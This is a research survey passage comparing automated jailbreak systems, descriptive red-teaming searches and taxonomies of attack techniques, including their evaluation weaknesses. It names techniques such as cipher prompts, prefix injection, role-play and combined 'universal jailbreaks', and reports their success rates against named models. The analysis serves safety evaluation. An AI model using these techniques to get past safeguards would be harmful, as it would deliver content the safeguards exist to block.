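All of these systems keep or prefer entries that help the attacker. SRTJ tracks each rule's success rate, but when an attack that combines several rules succeeds, every rule gets credit, including any that contributed nothing. JailbreakSkill keeps a new skill if it works on at least one request for which all earlier attempts had failed. If a skill has an independent 1% chance of working on each of 100 such requests, it has a 63% chance of being kept. Keeping such skills is reasonable for an attacker who can make many queries, but the fact that a skill was kept is weak evidence that its description is correct.

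The four papers report the following tests of the entries themselves.

| System | Human check of entries | Test without the summariser | Library moved to another target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 20 cases | None | Yes, six new targets |
| ASTRA | None | Yes | None, only to other attackers and another set of requests |
| SRTJ | None | Only with other parts of the memory removed too | None |
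| JailbreakSkill | None | None | Yes, seven skills on two new targets |

The one human check is small. Five people from outside the AutoDAN-Turbo team saw an attack prompt and chose the best summary from the summariser's own, three written for other prompts, and "other". The three alternatives were among those closest in wording to the summariser's answer, which made the task harder. The researchers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

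$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa was 0.81 when Gemma 7B wrote the summaries and 0.63 when Llama 2 70B did. With five options, chance agreement is about one in five, so these values correspond to 17 and 14 matching answers out of 20. The 95% confidence interval for Gemma 7B's share of matching answers runs from about 64% to 95%.

The evaluators judged a single prompt without seeing the weaker attempt or the target's replies, so they could only check whether a summary fitted the text. They didn't have to explain why the attack succeeded. "Storytelling" would pass this test for the limerick attack, because the prompt does contain a story. The result suggests that a fairly small model can usually describe what an attack looks like, which is useful, but it isn't evidence that the description is faithful.

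ASTRA has the best test of what a summariser contributes. When Liu, Chen and colleagues replaced the entries with raw logs, the average success rate across five targets fell from 71.9% to 61.7%, and the average number of queries per success rose from 2.9 to 3.9. So the summaries help an attacker more than the logs do. But each entry contains a description, an example and a guide, and the test removed all three together, so the description might account for very little of the difference. In another test, a weaker model served as both attacker and summariser, and success against GPT-4o fell from 93.8% to 81.5%, but that drop could come from either role.

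Li and colleagues report a substantial drop when they replaced SRTJ's memory with a plain store of successful prompts. This change removed the definitions, but also the filtering and the promotion of successful rules.

JailbreakSkill's gains are harder to interpret. Its success rate against GPT-5.4 on one benchmark rose from 13.9% to 62.5% after it diagnosed its failures and wrote new skills, but its limit also rose from 10 attempts per request to 30. The four rival methods gained between 9 and 16 percentage points from the same increase, so the extra attempts probably explain only part of the 49-point rise. Wen and colleagues don't report a version that writes new skills without the diagnosis, so it's unclear whether the diagnosis helped.

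### Moving a library to another target

If a description captures a general weakness, the strategy should often work on other models too. Liu, Li and colleagues froze their library of 21 strategies and used it on six new targets with the same attacker. The attacks succeeded on 27.5% of requests against the original target and on 31.8% to 48.0% against the others, but some of the new targets were easier to break anyway. The library had its highest success rate on Gemini Pro, where TAP, an older method with no strategy library, reached 57.4%. TAP did worse than the frozen library on the other five, so the library probably helped. But the attacker was instructed to mimic the stored example prompts, so the examples may have transferred rather than the ideas in the definitions.

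Wen and colleagues tested seven of their most productive skills on new requests, using the same attack prompts for every target. On average, the skills succeeded 36.2% of the time on the models they were developed against, 40.6% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 25.6% on GLM 5.2. Results varied widely between skills. One fell from 44.4% on its original target to 22.2% on DeepSeek and zero on GLM, while another rose from 33.9% to 60.7% on DeepSeek and 55.4% on GLM. A reader who understood these strategies should be able to predict which would work on other models, but none of the four papers tests whether anyone can.

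Strategies can also stop working as targets improve. The 2024 paper reports a success rate of 88.5% against GPT-4 Turbo. When Wen and colleagues ran the same method against GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark, it succeeded on 3.0% of requests with 10 queries each, and 7.0% with 30. The two studies used different judges and budgets, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but an old library is a poor guide to which attacks work on a current model. Developers should at least record when each entry worked and on which target.

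### Tools for human readers

Other tools summarise transcripts for people rather than for an attacker. Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, is meant to show how people use an AI model without exposing individual conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, such as by stating what the user wanted. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model names each group after reading examples from that group and its neighbours. The neighbouring examples show the model what the name needs to exclude, which helps with a problem that AutoDAN-Turbo's summariser has. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy that a person can browse.

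The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is much stronger evidence than 20 multiple-choice questions, but it concerns a different task. The text of a conversation usually makes its topic clear, but not why a safeguard failed. Clio might reliably group a thousand attacks as "requests for verse in stories" even if the stories had nothing to do with why the attacks succeeded.

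The research organisation Transluce released Docent in 2025 to help people read large numbers of transcripts from AI agents. A user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and a model searches the transcripts for it and groups what it finds. The answers link to the relevant passages, so a reader can check a summary in seconds, which none of the attack libraries makes easy. Users can also edit a transcript and rerun the agent from that point. An engineer could test the limerick attack this way by removing the village contest and seeing whether the target still writes the poem.

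## Searching over descriptions instead of prompts

Summarisers start with a prompt and then describe it, but a search can also start with the description. It proposes one, has a model write many prompts that fit it, and scores the description by how well those prompts do. Under the limerick rule, the search might propose "The user asks for verse as part of a story" and test it on 16 new requests. If only two of them get a limerick, the description scores badly and the search moves on, even if "Storytelling" sounded convincing enough for a summariser to store after one success.

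### How abstractive red-teaming works

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. They mainly wanted to find ordinary questions that make a model depart from its intended character, rather than jailbreaks. They define that character with 12 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, such as "The assistant should not be sexist."

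The system searches over categories, which are texts that each describe a set of queries, usually as a list of short sentences called attributes. One example category has two attributes, that the query is in Chinese and that it asks about family roles. Thousands of different messages fit that category, so a failure that is common within it could easily turn up in real use.

To get realistic queries, the researchers collected 1.4 million opening messages from public chat datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten attributes for each message, and the researchers combined these into categories of one to four attributes. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models on this data: a category generator, which writes similar categories, and a query generator, which writes a message that fits a given category.

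To score a category $c$, the system draws $k = 16$ queries $x_i$ from the query generator, collects the target's replies $y_i$, and averages the scores that a reward model $r$ gives them:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x_i, y_i)$$

Each principle has its own reward model, trained on GPT-4.1-Mini's choices about which of two exchanges violates the principle more. The scores are therefore relative. We can use them to compare target models on the same principle, but not to compare one principle with another, and a score of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of violations. An optional filter gives the minimum score to any query that asks too openly for bad behaviour.

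Category-level reinforcement learning (CRL), one of two search algorithms tested, trains the category generator to write higher-scoring categories. It keeps the query generator fixed, so the search can't succeed just by improving a single prompt.

Query-category iteration (QCI) searches without any training. It keeps a pool of the five highest-scoring queries found so far and asks Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write five attributes that they share. It then tests 240 new queries, 40 from unrelated random categories and the rest from random subsets of the five attributes. The best of these enter the pool, and Claude writes a new category, which the next round tests. If an attribute contributes nothing, queries written without it should score just as well, so it will tend to drop out.

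### What the searches found

Each search could send 102,400 queries to the target. The baseline spent the same number on random categories from the untrained generator. On Llama 3.1 8B, both algorithms beat the baseline on all 12 principles, and CRL beat QCI on 11 of them. QCI usually found good categories with fewer queries. These are the mean scores of the best categories for four of the principles, averaged over three runs:

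| Principle | Random categories | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Sexism | −0.92 | 8.85 | 6.91 |
| Religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| Illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |

The study covers seven target models, but its measured comparison tests only Llama on all 12 principles. It tests Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4.1-Mini on four, and the three Claude models appear only in examples, so the results don't show which of the seven keeps to its character best.

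The examples come from searches with the filter on. GPT-4.1-Mini included improvised weapons in a list of prison survival items. When asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested several kinds of fraud. Other examples are debatable. Claude Sonnet 4 was counted as claiming a life history because its chatty first-person essay about the Spring Festival mentions a childhood, but many readers would take the essay as fiction. A high score is therefore a reason to read the reply, as with the cat question.

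Rahn and colleagues tested one category of prompt, requests in Russian for a set number of drawbacks of Paris based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in about 29% of its replies. They then changed one attribute of the category at a time, for example by replacing Russian with Polish or Paris with Rome, and all 20 changes lowered the rate. None of the summariser libraries has comparable evidence that each part of a description matters, but this result covers only one category, chosen because it was interesting.

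A rate like this can matter even if the category is rare. Suppose a model answers 10 million messages a day and one in 100,000 fits the category. Then about 100 messages a day fit, and about 29 of them get such a reply. A fixed test of a few thousand prompts would probably contain no such message.

### From ordinary questions to jailbreaks

In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Rahn and colleagues write of their opening examples that "none are jailbreaks". But with the filter off, they often found categories that look like someone trying to jailbreak the model. For the principle against abusing the user, CRL found a category with more than ten attributes, including profanity in Spanish and explicit instructions to be hostile. GPT-4.1-Mini insulted the user even in the lowest-scoring of the sampled replies. So the method can find jailbreak strategies, but a developer would have to change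 several things to use it for that purpose.

A category mixes what the user wants with how the user asks for it. That is fine for ordinary questions, where the topic may well be part of the problem. But in a search for universal jailbreaks, the algorithm could raise its score just by moving to easier topics. To prevent this, the developer would need to use a fixed, varied set of forbidden requests, search only over ways of asking, and average the score over the whole set.

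The mean score also measures the risk to ordinary users better than the risk from attackers. Ordinary users don't choose their wording to break the model, so the average over a category is a fair estimate of what they will encounter. An attacker can try many prompts from a category and needs only one to work, so a category that is nearly harmless on average may still be a serious jailbreak.

The query generator was trained on the opening messages of public chats, so it will rarely write a query in cipher and can't write a conversation that escalates over ten turns. Those attacks would need a different generator, and probably different training data.

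### Grids, programs and internal directions

Other systems search over something more abstract than single prompts, but not always over descriptions.

An early example, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), uses a grid to keep attacks varied. One side lists ten types of risk, such as fraud, and the other lists ten styles of attack, such as role-play or misspellings. At each step, the system picks an existing prompt and a different cell. A model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, first for the risk and then for the style. A judge compares the target's replies to the new prompt and the prompt already in the cell, and the system keeps the more effective prompt. After 2,000 steps against Llama 2 7B, about 92% of the grid's 100 prompts worked.

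The result is easy to browse, but the labels are instructions to the model that rewrites the prompts, and the system doesn't check whether the model followed them. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this design partly because a classifier could assign prompts to the wrong cells. One of their two final evaluations checks that the reply matches the cell's type of risk, but neither checks the style.

The system also discards new prompts that are too similar to their source prompt. Without this rule, success rose to 99%, but the overlap in wording between prompts nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical, because the system was reusing its most effective prompts across cells. A reader of that grid would see 100 labelled weaknesses where there might be only a few. A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps several prompts in each cell, which gives a reviewer more to compare,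 but it still sorts prompts by risk and style.

AutoRISE, a system developed at Microsoft (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, *AUTORISE*, 2026), searches over programs. A coding agent edits a Python file that generates attacks. A separate program, which the agent can't change, runs the file for five minutes and has three judge models vote on the replies. The success rate makes up 60% of the final score, and the rest rewards variety and coverage. Before each edit, the agent forms a hypothesis about the previous result, and afterwards it logs the hypothesis, the edit and the outcome in its research notes.

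The code records exactly how the system built its prompts, except for text written by any model the code calls. The notes are less reliable because AutoRISE keeps an edit if the score rises, whether or not the hypothesis was right. If the agent adds a new framing and also makes the prompts longer, the notes may attribute the higher score to the framing when the length caused it. A few transcripts are also weak evidence for any explanation, because a prompt that works once often fails when repeated. When Gautam and colleagues replayed prompts that had worked, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

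One of their experiments bears directly on what a search over text can miss. They ran three versions of AutoRISE against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds each:

| What the agent could change | Mean success rate, rounds 18–30 | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only, such as how often to use each technique | 46% | 55% |
| Numbers, and new techniques written as text | 64% | 83% |
| The whole program | 79% | 85% |

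The text version almost matched the full version in its best round but didn't sustain that performance, because its new techniques soon produced prompts much like the earlier ones. The full version could write code that combined techniques and chose between them based on the type of harm. This is a single comparison on one target, but it suggests that a search limited to separate text descriptions misses some effective attacks.

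The third system searches inside a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, who are not the team behind AutoDAN-Turbo, start with 100 strategies written by a model, each in 100 paraphrases. For each strategy they train a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's internal activity when added to it. With the vector added, a small model called Qwen3 4B writes that strategy when asked for any jailbreak strategy. The researchers then find the main directions $c_i$ in which the vectors differ from their mean $\mu$, and make new vectors by mixing these directions at random:

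$$v_{\text{new}} = \mu + \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad w_i \sim N(0, \lambda_i)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how much the original vectors vary along direction $c_i$. Qwen3 then writes a new strategy in words while the software adds $v_{\text{new}}$ to its activations. A second model turns the strategy and a forbidden request into a prompt.

A person can read each strategy's name and description, but the directions have no names. They also come from the model that writes the strategies, so a direction might show how Qwen3 represents the difference between role-play and logical tricks, but not why the target fails.

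The model that writes the prompts is even harder to interpret. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends mainly on whether the target answers the forbidden request, so training does little to make it follow the strategy closely. On Llama 2 7B, the full system succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 30% when an untrained model wrote prompts from a strategy and a request. Raising the number of starting strategies from 20 to 100 made the new strategies far more varied (their average distance rose from 0.18 to 0.50), but the success rate stayed between 76% and 79%. Much of the attack's strength seems to come from what the prompt writer learned in training, which is not in the strategy descriptions.

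The strategies do matter to some extent. When other models supplied strategies to the same prompt writer, success on Llama 2 7B ranged from 49% with Gemma 1.1 7B to 76% with GPT-4 Turbo. A good test of how much they matter would be to give the prompt writer one strategy and label the result with another. If success hardly changed, the labels would have little to do with why the prompts work.

| System | Searches over | A person can read | What stays hidden |
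|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive red-teaming | Categories of queries | The category, sample queries and a score | Anything the query generator adds |
| Rainbow Teaming | Cells in a grid | One prompt for each pair of labels | Whether the labelled style made the prompt work |
| AutoRISE | Programs | The code and the agent's notes | Why the target complied |
| STAR | Directions inside the strategy writer | A name and description for each strategy | What the directions mean and what the prompt writer learned |

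### Legibility by construction

These methods start with a description and generate prompts from it, so that nobody has to work out afterwards what the prompts have in common. Abstractive red-teaming partly achieves this, because it scores each category on fresh queries. But the score also depends on the model that writes the queries, and that model can add things the category doesn't mention.

One of the categories that Rahn and colleagues found led Gemma to suggest tools for breaking into wireless networks. Its four attributes concern technical help with WiFi, technical vocabulary, a user with some experience, and a problem in IT or networking, but all three sample queries are about a forgotten or rejected password. An engineer who tested the category by asking about a slow router would probably see nothing wrong. Another category concerns advertisements that reflect the attitudes of the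 early 20th century, but two of its three sample queries ask about the 1950s. The researchers chose which samples to print, so these cases don't show how common such mismatches are.

The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the share of generated prompts that contain some unmentioned feature, $s_1$ the success rate with the feature and $s_0$ the rate without it. The description then appears to succeed at the rate

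$$q\,s_1 + (1-q)\,s_0$$

Suppose the description is "asks for funny verse about a village", and 12 of the 16 requests generated from it also happen to ask for five lines. Nine of those 12 get a limerick and the other four requests don't, so the description scores 9 out of 16, or 56%. If an engineer writes new requests from the same description and only one in ten asks for five lines, the rate falls to 7.5%. Having a different model or a person write the second batch is an easy way to catch when a score depends on a detail missing from the description, and formal tests of whether a description is sufficient build on the same idea.

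Attributes can also get credit they don't deserve. SURF, a related search tool that Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, used to find odd behaviour in current models, gives each attribute $a$ a weight

$$w(a) = \sum_j s_j \,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where $s_j$ is the score of a saved prompt and $A_j$ is the set of attributes used to write it. If "asks for a numbered list" keeps appearing alongside the attribute that really causes the failure, both gain weight.

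Murray and colleagues don't treat the attributes as explanations. They write that the features that trigger the behaviour are "not directly observable", and they built a second tool, TURF, to look for them in a model's training data. In one puzzling example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5+8=13 and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. A developer could learn from a category which questions get this kind of reply, but not why. TURF might find the reason, but only someone with the training data could use it.

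The search can't produce explanations based on what a query lacks, because the instructions for writing attributes in abstractive red-teaming forbid mentioning it. This rule is sensible, since every query lacks almost everything, but it excludes the true explanation in the earlier limerick example, where the attack worked because the last message didn't contain the word "limerick". The search could still find a category whose queries tend not to contain the word. That category would score well, but its description would point the engineer to a different explanation.

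Optimisation can also make the descriptions harder to use. CRL's best categories sometimes have ten or more attributes, and some specify exact words for the query to include. Such a category is closer to a prompt than to a strategy, and a reader can't tell which attributes matter. QCI's limit of five attributes keeps its categories more general, which may justify its slightly lower scores when a person has to act on the result.

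Other attacks are easy to describe but hard to carry out from a description alone. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, AutoRISE's starting techniques stalled at success rates of 1–2%. The agent then wrote code for two new techniques, a cipher that the prompt teaches by example and a long run of harmless examples placed before the request. Together they produced 97% of the successes in that run. Each can be described in a sentence, but a model that writes prompts from that sentence alone may make mistakes when applying a random cipher. The optimised prefixes that got past Anthropic's classifiers have no known description, so a search that has to start from a description would be very unlikely to find them.

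## Sorting attacks into categories and keeping the taxonomy current

A developer with thousands of logged attacks and hundreds of descriptions still has to work out whether this month's findings are new, which kinds of attack the tests have missed, and whether a fix stopped a whole group of attacks or just one wording. A taxonomy, which is a maintained set of categories with rules for assigning attacks to them, lets people answer these questions by counting. Unlike an entry in an attacker's strategy library, which only has to help with the next attack, a category has to mean the same thing to everyone who uses it.

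The categories also influence what gets tested. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, a 2026 paper from the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues warn that famous jailbreaks tend to dominate a test set if nobody plans its coverage. A model can then score well just by resisting the famous ones.

### Harm, technique and weakness

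People often confuse the harm an attacker asked for, the technique they used, and the weakness that let the request through. The three are easy to tell apart in the version of the limerick example where the target was actually reacting to the word "limerick".

| Fact | Limerick attack | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A forbidden limerick | The request |
| Technique | Setting the request in a village contest and asking for the poem in pieces | The whole conversation |
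| Weakness | A safeguard that depends on one word | Experiments on the target |

Harm and technique vary independently, as Rao, Vashistha and colleagues pointed out in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023). An attacker could use the village contest to get a sonnet instead, or ask in code for the limerick. An official deciding on a release may care most about harms, while an engineer usually needs the techniques, so a good record includes both, with a separate field for severity.

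The weakness that an attack exploits is harder to establish. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two general weaknesses. The first is competing objectives, where the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its safety training. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model can handle a kind of input that its safety training didn't cover. Several techniques can exploit the same weakness. For example, ciphers and rare languages probably both exploit mismatched generalisation. One technique can also exploit different weaknesses in different models.

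Taxonomies that claim to classify attacks by mechanism usually classify them by technique. Maple and colleagues call theirs "mechanism-first", but it sorts attacks by how the attacker changes a single prompt, and labellers place each attack by what they can observe in its text. This is sensible because other people can check the labels. However, two attacks in the same category may exploit different weaknesses, so a repair that stops one won't necessarily stop the other.

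### Where the categories come from

One way to build a taxonomy is to ask attackers what they do. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attack language models and sorted their accounts into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Interviews can capture an attacker's reasons, which a log usually doesn't contain. But attackers can only report what they know they are doing, and they may be wrong about which part of an attack mattered.

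*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset, which sorts attacks into seven tactics developed through commercial testing. The dataset contains 537 jailbreak conversations by professional red-teamers, whose notes on their reasoning informed the labels. The categories reflect what experienced people found useful against the defences of 2024. Because the dataset includes only successful attacks, it provides little information about tactics that failed then but might work on a newer model.

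Maple and colleagues built their taxonomy mainly from the literature. They collected papers and public lists of attacks from 2015 to 2025, drafted a tree from existing knowledge, and then tried to place every attack in it, revising the tree when an attack fitted in two places or none. The resulting tree has four families, which divide into eight categories and 17 narrower types. Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning. Encoding abuse hides the request in a code or an unusual format. Overt carriers include role-play and open instructions to ignore the rules. Composition and ordering attacks depend on how the parts of a prompt fit together.

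Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used this taxonomy to choose 12 attacks for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, including at least one from each category. They tested the attacks on eight open-weight models but left one attack out of the results because of a problem with their automated judge. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them, and role-play and templates were among the most effective. With so few attacks, though, a category's result may depend on one or two of them, so a different role-play attack, for example, might have done much better or worse.

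Clustering starts without a list of categories. For *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) had a model describe the tactics in real conversations between users and chatbots. Software then grouped the roughly 105,000 descriptions into about 5,700 clusters. Clustering can reveal techniques that nobody has named yet, but no labeller can choose reliably among 5,700 options. The number of clusters also depends on how similar two descriptions must be to share one, as with the duplicates in ASTRA's library.

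JailExpert, an attack system from 2025, groups its past attacks by how the embedding of the finished prompt differs from that of the original request. Subtracting the request's embedding should remove some of the topic, so the groups probably match techniques more closely than ordinary clusters of prompts would. The groups have no definitions, so someone would have to read the examples and write rules before other people could use them.

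### Seven families from a student challenge

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) combined existing taxonomies with evidence from a structured challenge. They gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva 7B, a model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included eliciting gender bias and getting the model to reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled every technique they found in each conversation.

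| Label | What the attacker does | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role or sets a scene | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Adds instructions that compete with the model's rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Splits up the request or buries it in a complicated task | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses arguments, emotion or pressure | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
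| Data poisoning | Plants bad examples or false premises, or escalates gradually | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| *No technique* | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |
| *Automatic attacks* | Reuses a trigger that an optimiser found | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |

The last two rows are extra categories outside the seven families. Most conversations have several labels, so the counts for the families alone add up to 2,296. As with SRTJ's rules, every family in a successful conversation gets credit for the success. The tasks also varied in difficulty. On the task that involved breaking an arbitrary rule, 48% of attempts succeeded, so a family that students often used there would look stronger than it is.

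The row for automatic attacks shows how much a ranking can depend on how labellers categorise attacks. It describes how an attack was made, whereas the seven families describe what an attack does. A trigger phrase found by an optimiser would also fit "lexical techniques", a subcategory of encoding and obfuscation. If Giarrusso and colleagues had put all 51 automatic attacks there, and none of them already counted towards encoding and obfuscation, that family's success rate would have been 25 out of 190, or 13.2%, which would have moved it from least effective to the middle of the table.

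Broad families can also hide big differences between techniques. Goal conflict succeeded only 11.9% of the time overall, but one of its techniques, prefix injection, succeeded 31.1% of the time. This technique plants words that the model treats as part of the earlier conversation or the start of its own answer. An engineer who looked only at the family's average would probably give prefix injection too low a priority.

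Some names also need care. "Data poisoning" here means manipulating the conversation, but it usually means tampering with a model's training data, which Maple and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy. "Cognitive overload" sounds like a finding about why the model failed, but the labellers could see only that the attacker had made the task complicated.

### Does the taxonomy help a detector?

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether including a taxonomy in the prompt helps a model spot jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful conversations and asked it to name the technique or answer "benign". They excluded the tasks about hidden words, arbitrary rules and the system prompt, where malicious intent was a matter of opinion.

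| | Detected with the taxonomy | Missed with the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected without it** | 58 | 2 |
| **Missed without it** | 13 | 18 |

Detection rose from 60 conversations to 71, or from 65.9% to 78.0%. This is unlikely to be chance, since a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time if the taxonomy made no difference. But every conversation in the test was a jailbreak, so a detector that always answered "jailbreak" would have scored 100%. A long list of attack techniques might just make GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation a jailbreak. To find out, the researchers would need to include harmless conversations, especially ones with stories, games or unusual formatting.

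In a second experiment, GPT-5 had to identify the techniques likely to make the target comply. With the taxonomy, its average recall, the share of the human labels that it found, rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for families and from 0.14 to 0.20 for the next level down. It still missed about three quarters of the families, perhaps partly because the human annotators had labelled every technique present, while GPT-5 had to guess which ones would work.

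### When labellers disagree

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, label 100 attacks according to whether they use a fictional scenario.

| | Ben: fictional | Ben: not fictional |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: fictional** | 40 | 10 |
| **Ana: not fictional** | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 attacks. Each of them chooses "fictional" half the time, so they would agree on about 50 by chance. Cohen's kappa, the measure used to check AutoDAN-Turbo's summaries, is therefore

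$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.6$$

This means that they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The same 80% agreement can produce a much lower kappa. Suppose Ana and Ben each call 90 of the 100 attacks fictional and agree on 80 of those. They would be expected to agree on 82 attacks by chance, so kappa would be about −0.11. Each labeled ten attacks as not fictional, but they had none of those in common. Teams should therefore check agreement separately for each category, particularly the rare ones, because a new kind of attack will usually be rare at first.

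If labellers keep confusing the same two categories, the definitions may be the problem. The networking company Cisco separated prompt injection from jailbreaks in the first version of its taxonomy. According to Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, the distinction was hard to apply in practice, and forcing detectors to make it lowered the quality of the labels. The second version puts both under "Goal Hijacking" and records details such as the source of the input at a lower level of the taxonomy. This seems reasonable because, although the two differ, the text of an attack doesn't always show which one it is.

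### Attacks made from several techniques

Many attacks use more than one technique, and software can now combine techniques cheaply. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They sorted these by the role each one plays in an attack:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request
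- 21 augmentations, such as a persona or a false claim of authority
- 17 transformations, which encode the text or turn it into an image
- six follow-ups, which the attacker sends after the first reply

Each attack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. These parts can form more than 100 million combinations. In July 2026 the team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

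| Target | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, more than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks. The zero results for the other two models cover only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which had got past Anthropic's classifiers. The main comparison is between two ways of choosing combinations, so it doesn't measure how much better a combination works than a single technique.

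Attacks that combine several techniques are hard to classify under a scheme that allows only one label per attack. For example, a limerick attack might use a village contest as its pretext, ask the target to speak as a retired poet, write part of the request in code, and follow up by asking for the missing lines. Four labellers could reasonably put this attack in four different categories.

Maple and colleagues require labellers to choose each attack's dominant technique, and they set aside attacks that have no clear one. No attack is counted twice, so the category counts add up to the total, and results from different years are easier to compare. But the rule may exclude many of the combinations of techniques that FAR.AI's software easily produces, and labellers often can't tell from an attack's text which technique is dominant.

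A better record would list every technique along with its role. Developers could then estimate what each one contributes, as Timm and colleagues did with their random combinations. For a technique $t$, they calculated

$$\text{lift}(t) = P(\text{success} \mid t \text{ present}) - P(\text{success} \mid t \text{ absent})$$

The random search chose the parts largely independently, so the effects of the other techniques should roughly cancel out. The five techniques that the expert most favoured relative to the random search all had positive lift. Five that the expert never used had almost no lift or made attacks less successful. Some techniques helped across models and subjects, while others helped or hurt depending on the model or subject.

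An average like this can still miss techniques that only work together. For example, an instruction for decoding a message is useless without the encoded message, so its average lift might be close to zero. In the student challenge, the most effective pair of techniques succeeded in six of 20 conversations. This is a reason to track pairs too, although 20 conversations are too few for a reliable estimate.

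### Adding, splitting, merging and retiring

A taxonomy needs regular maintenance because both attacks and models change. The following procedure adapts the one that Maple and colleagues used to build theirs:

1. Collect the attacks that fitted two categories, fitted none, or fitted one only loosely.
2. Try to resolve these cases by tightening the definitions. Change the categories only if that fails.
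3. For an attack that still doesn't fit, write down what is new about it and look for others like it.
4. Add a provisional category and relabel the collection. Keep the category if it makes the attacks easier to tell apart.
5. Publish the change with the reason for it and an example on each side of the new boundary.

The third step stops the taxonomy from growing every time someone finds a strange prompt. A faster route exists for attacks that get wide press coverage, spread quickly among practitioners or interest standards bodies. This seems wise because people will ask about a well-known attack even if the taxonomy has no category for it.

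| Change | When to make it | What to do with old records |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Several attacks share a technique that no definition covers | Search "other" and the nearest categories for earlier cases |
| Split | A category contains techniques that labellers can tell apart and that need different repairs | Reread them, because the old label doesn't settle the new one |
| Merge | Labellers can't separate two categories reliably, or the difference never affects a decision | Convert the labels automatically and keep the originals |
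| Retire | Nobody has seen the technique for a long time or expects it to return | Keep the records and the definition, but stop assigning new attacks |

Changing the categories can create false trends. Suppose a team recorded 200 attacks under "fiction" last year, then splits the category and records 120 under "stories" and 80 under "games" this year. A chart that treats "stories" as the continuation of "fiction" will show a 40% fall, even though the total is still 200. To avoid this, the team should keep each attack's original label and note which version of the taxonomy it came from. It should also label one batch under both versions to measure the effect of the new definitions.

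ATT&CK, a much older catalogue of conventional cyberattack methods, is a useful model for keeping a taxonomy current. Its publisher, the US non-profit MITRE, distinguishes between revoking an entry (replacing it with another) and deprecating it (dropping it without a replacement). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe a release that split one large category, "Defense Evasion", into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". MITRE published a machine-readable list of changes and guidance on moving to the new categories. It also provided a table matching old entries to new ones, as Positive Technologies reported in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*. Some techniques appear under both new categories because an attacker's purpose isn't always clear.

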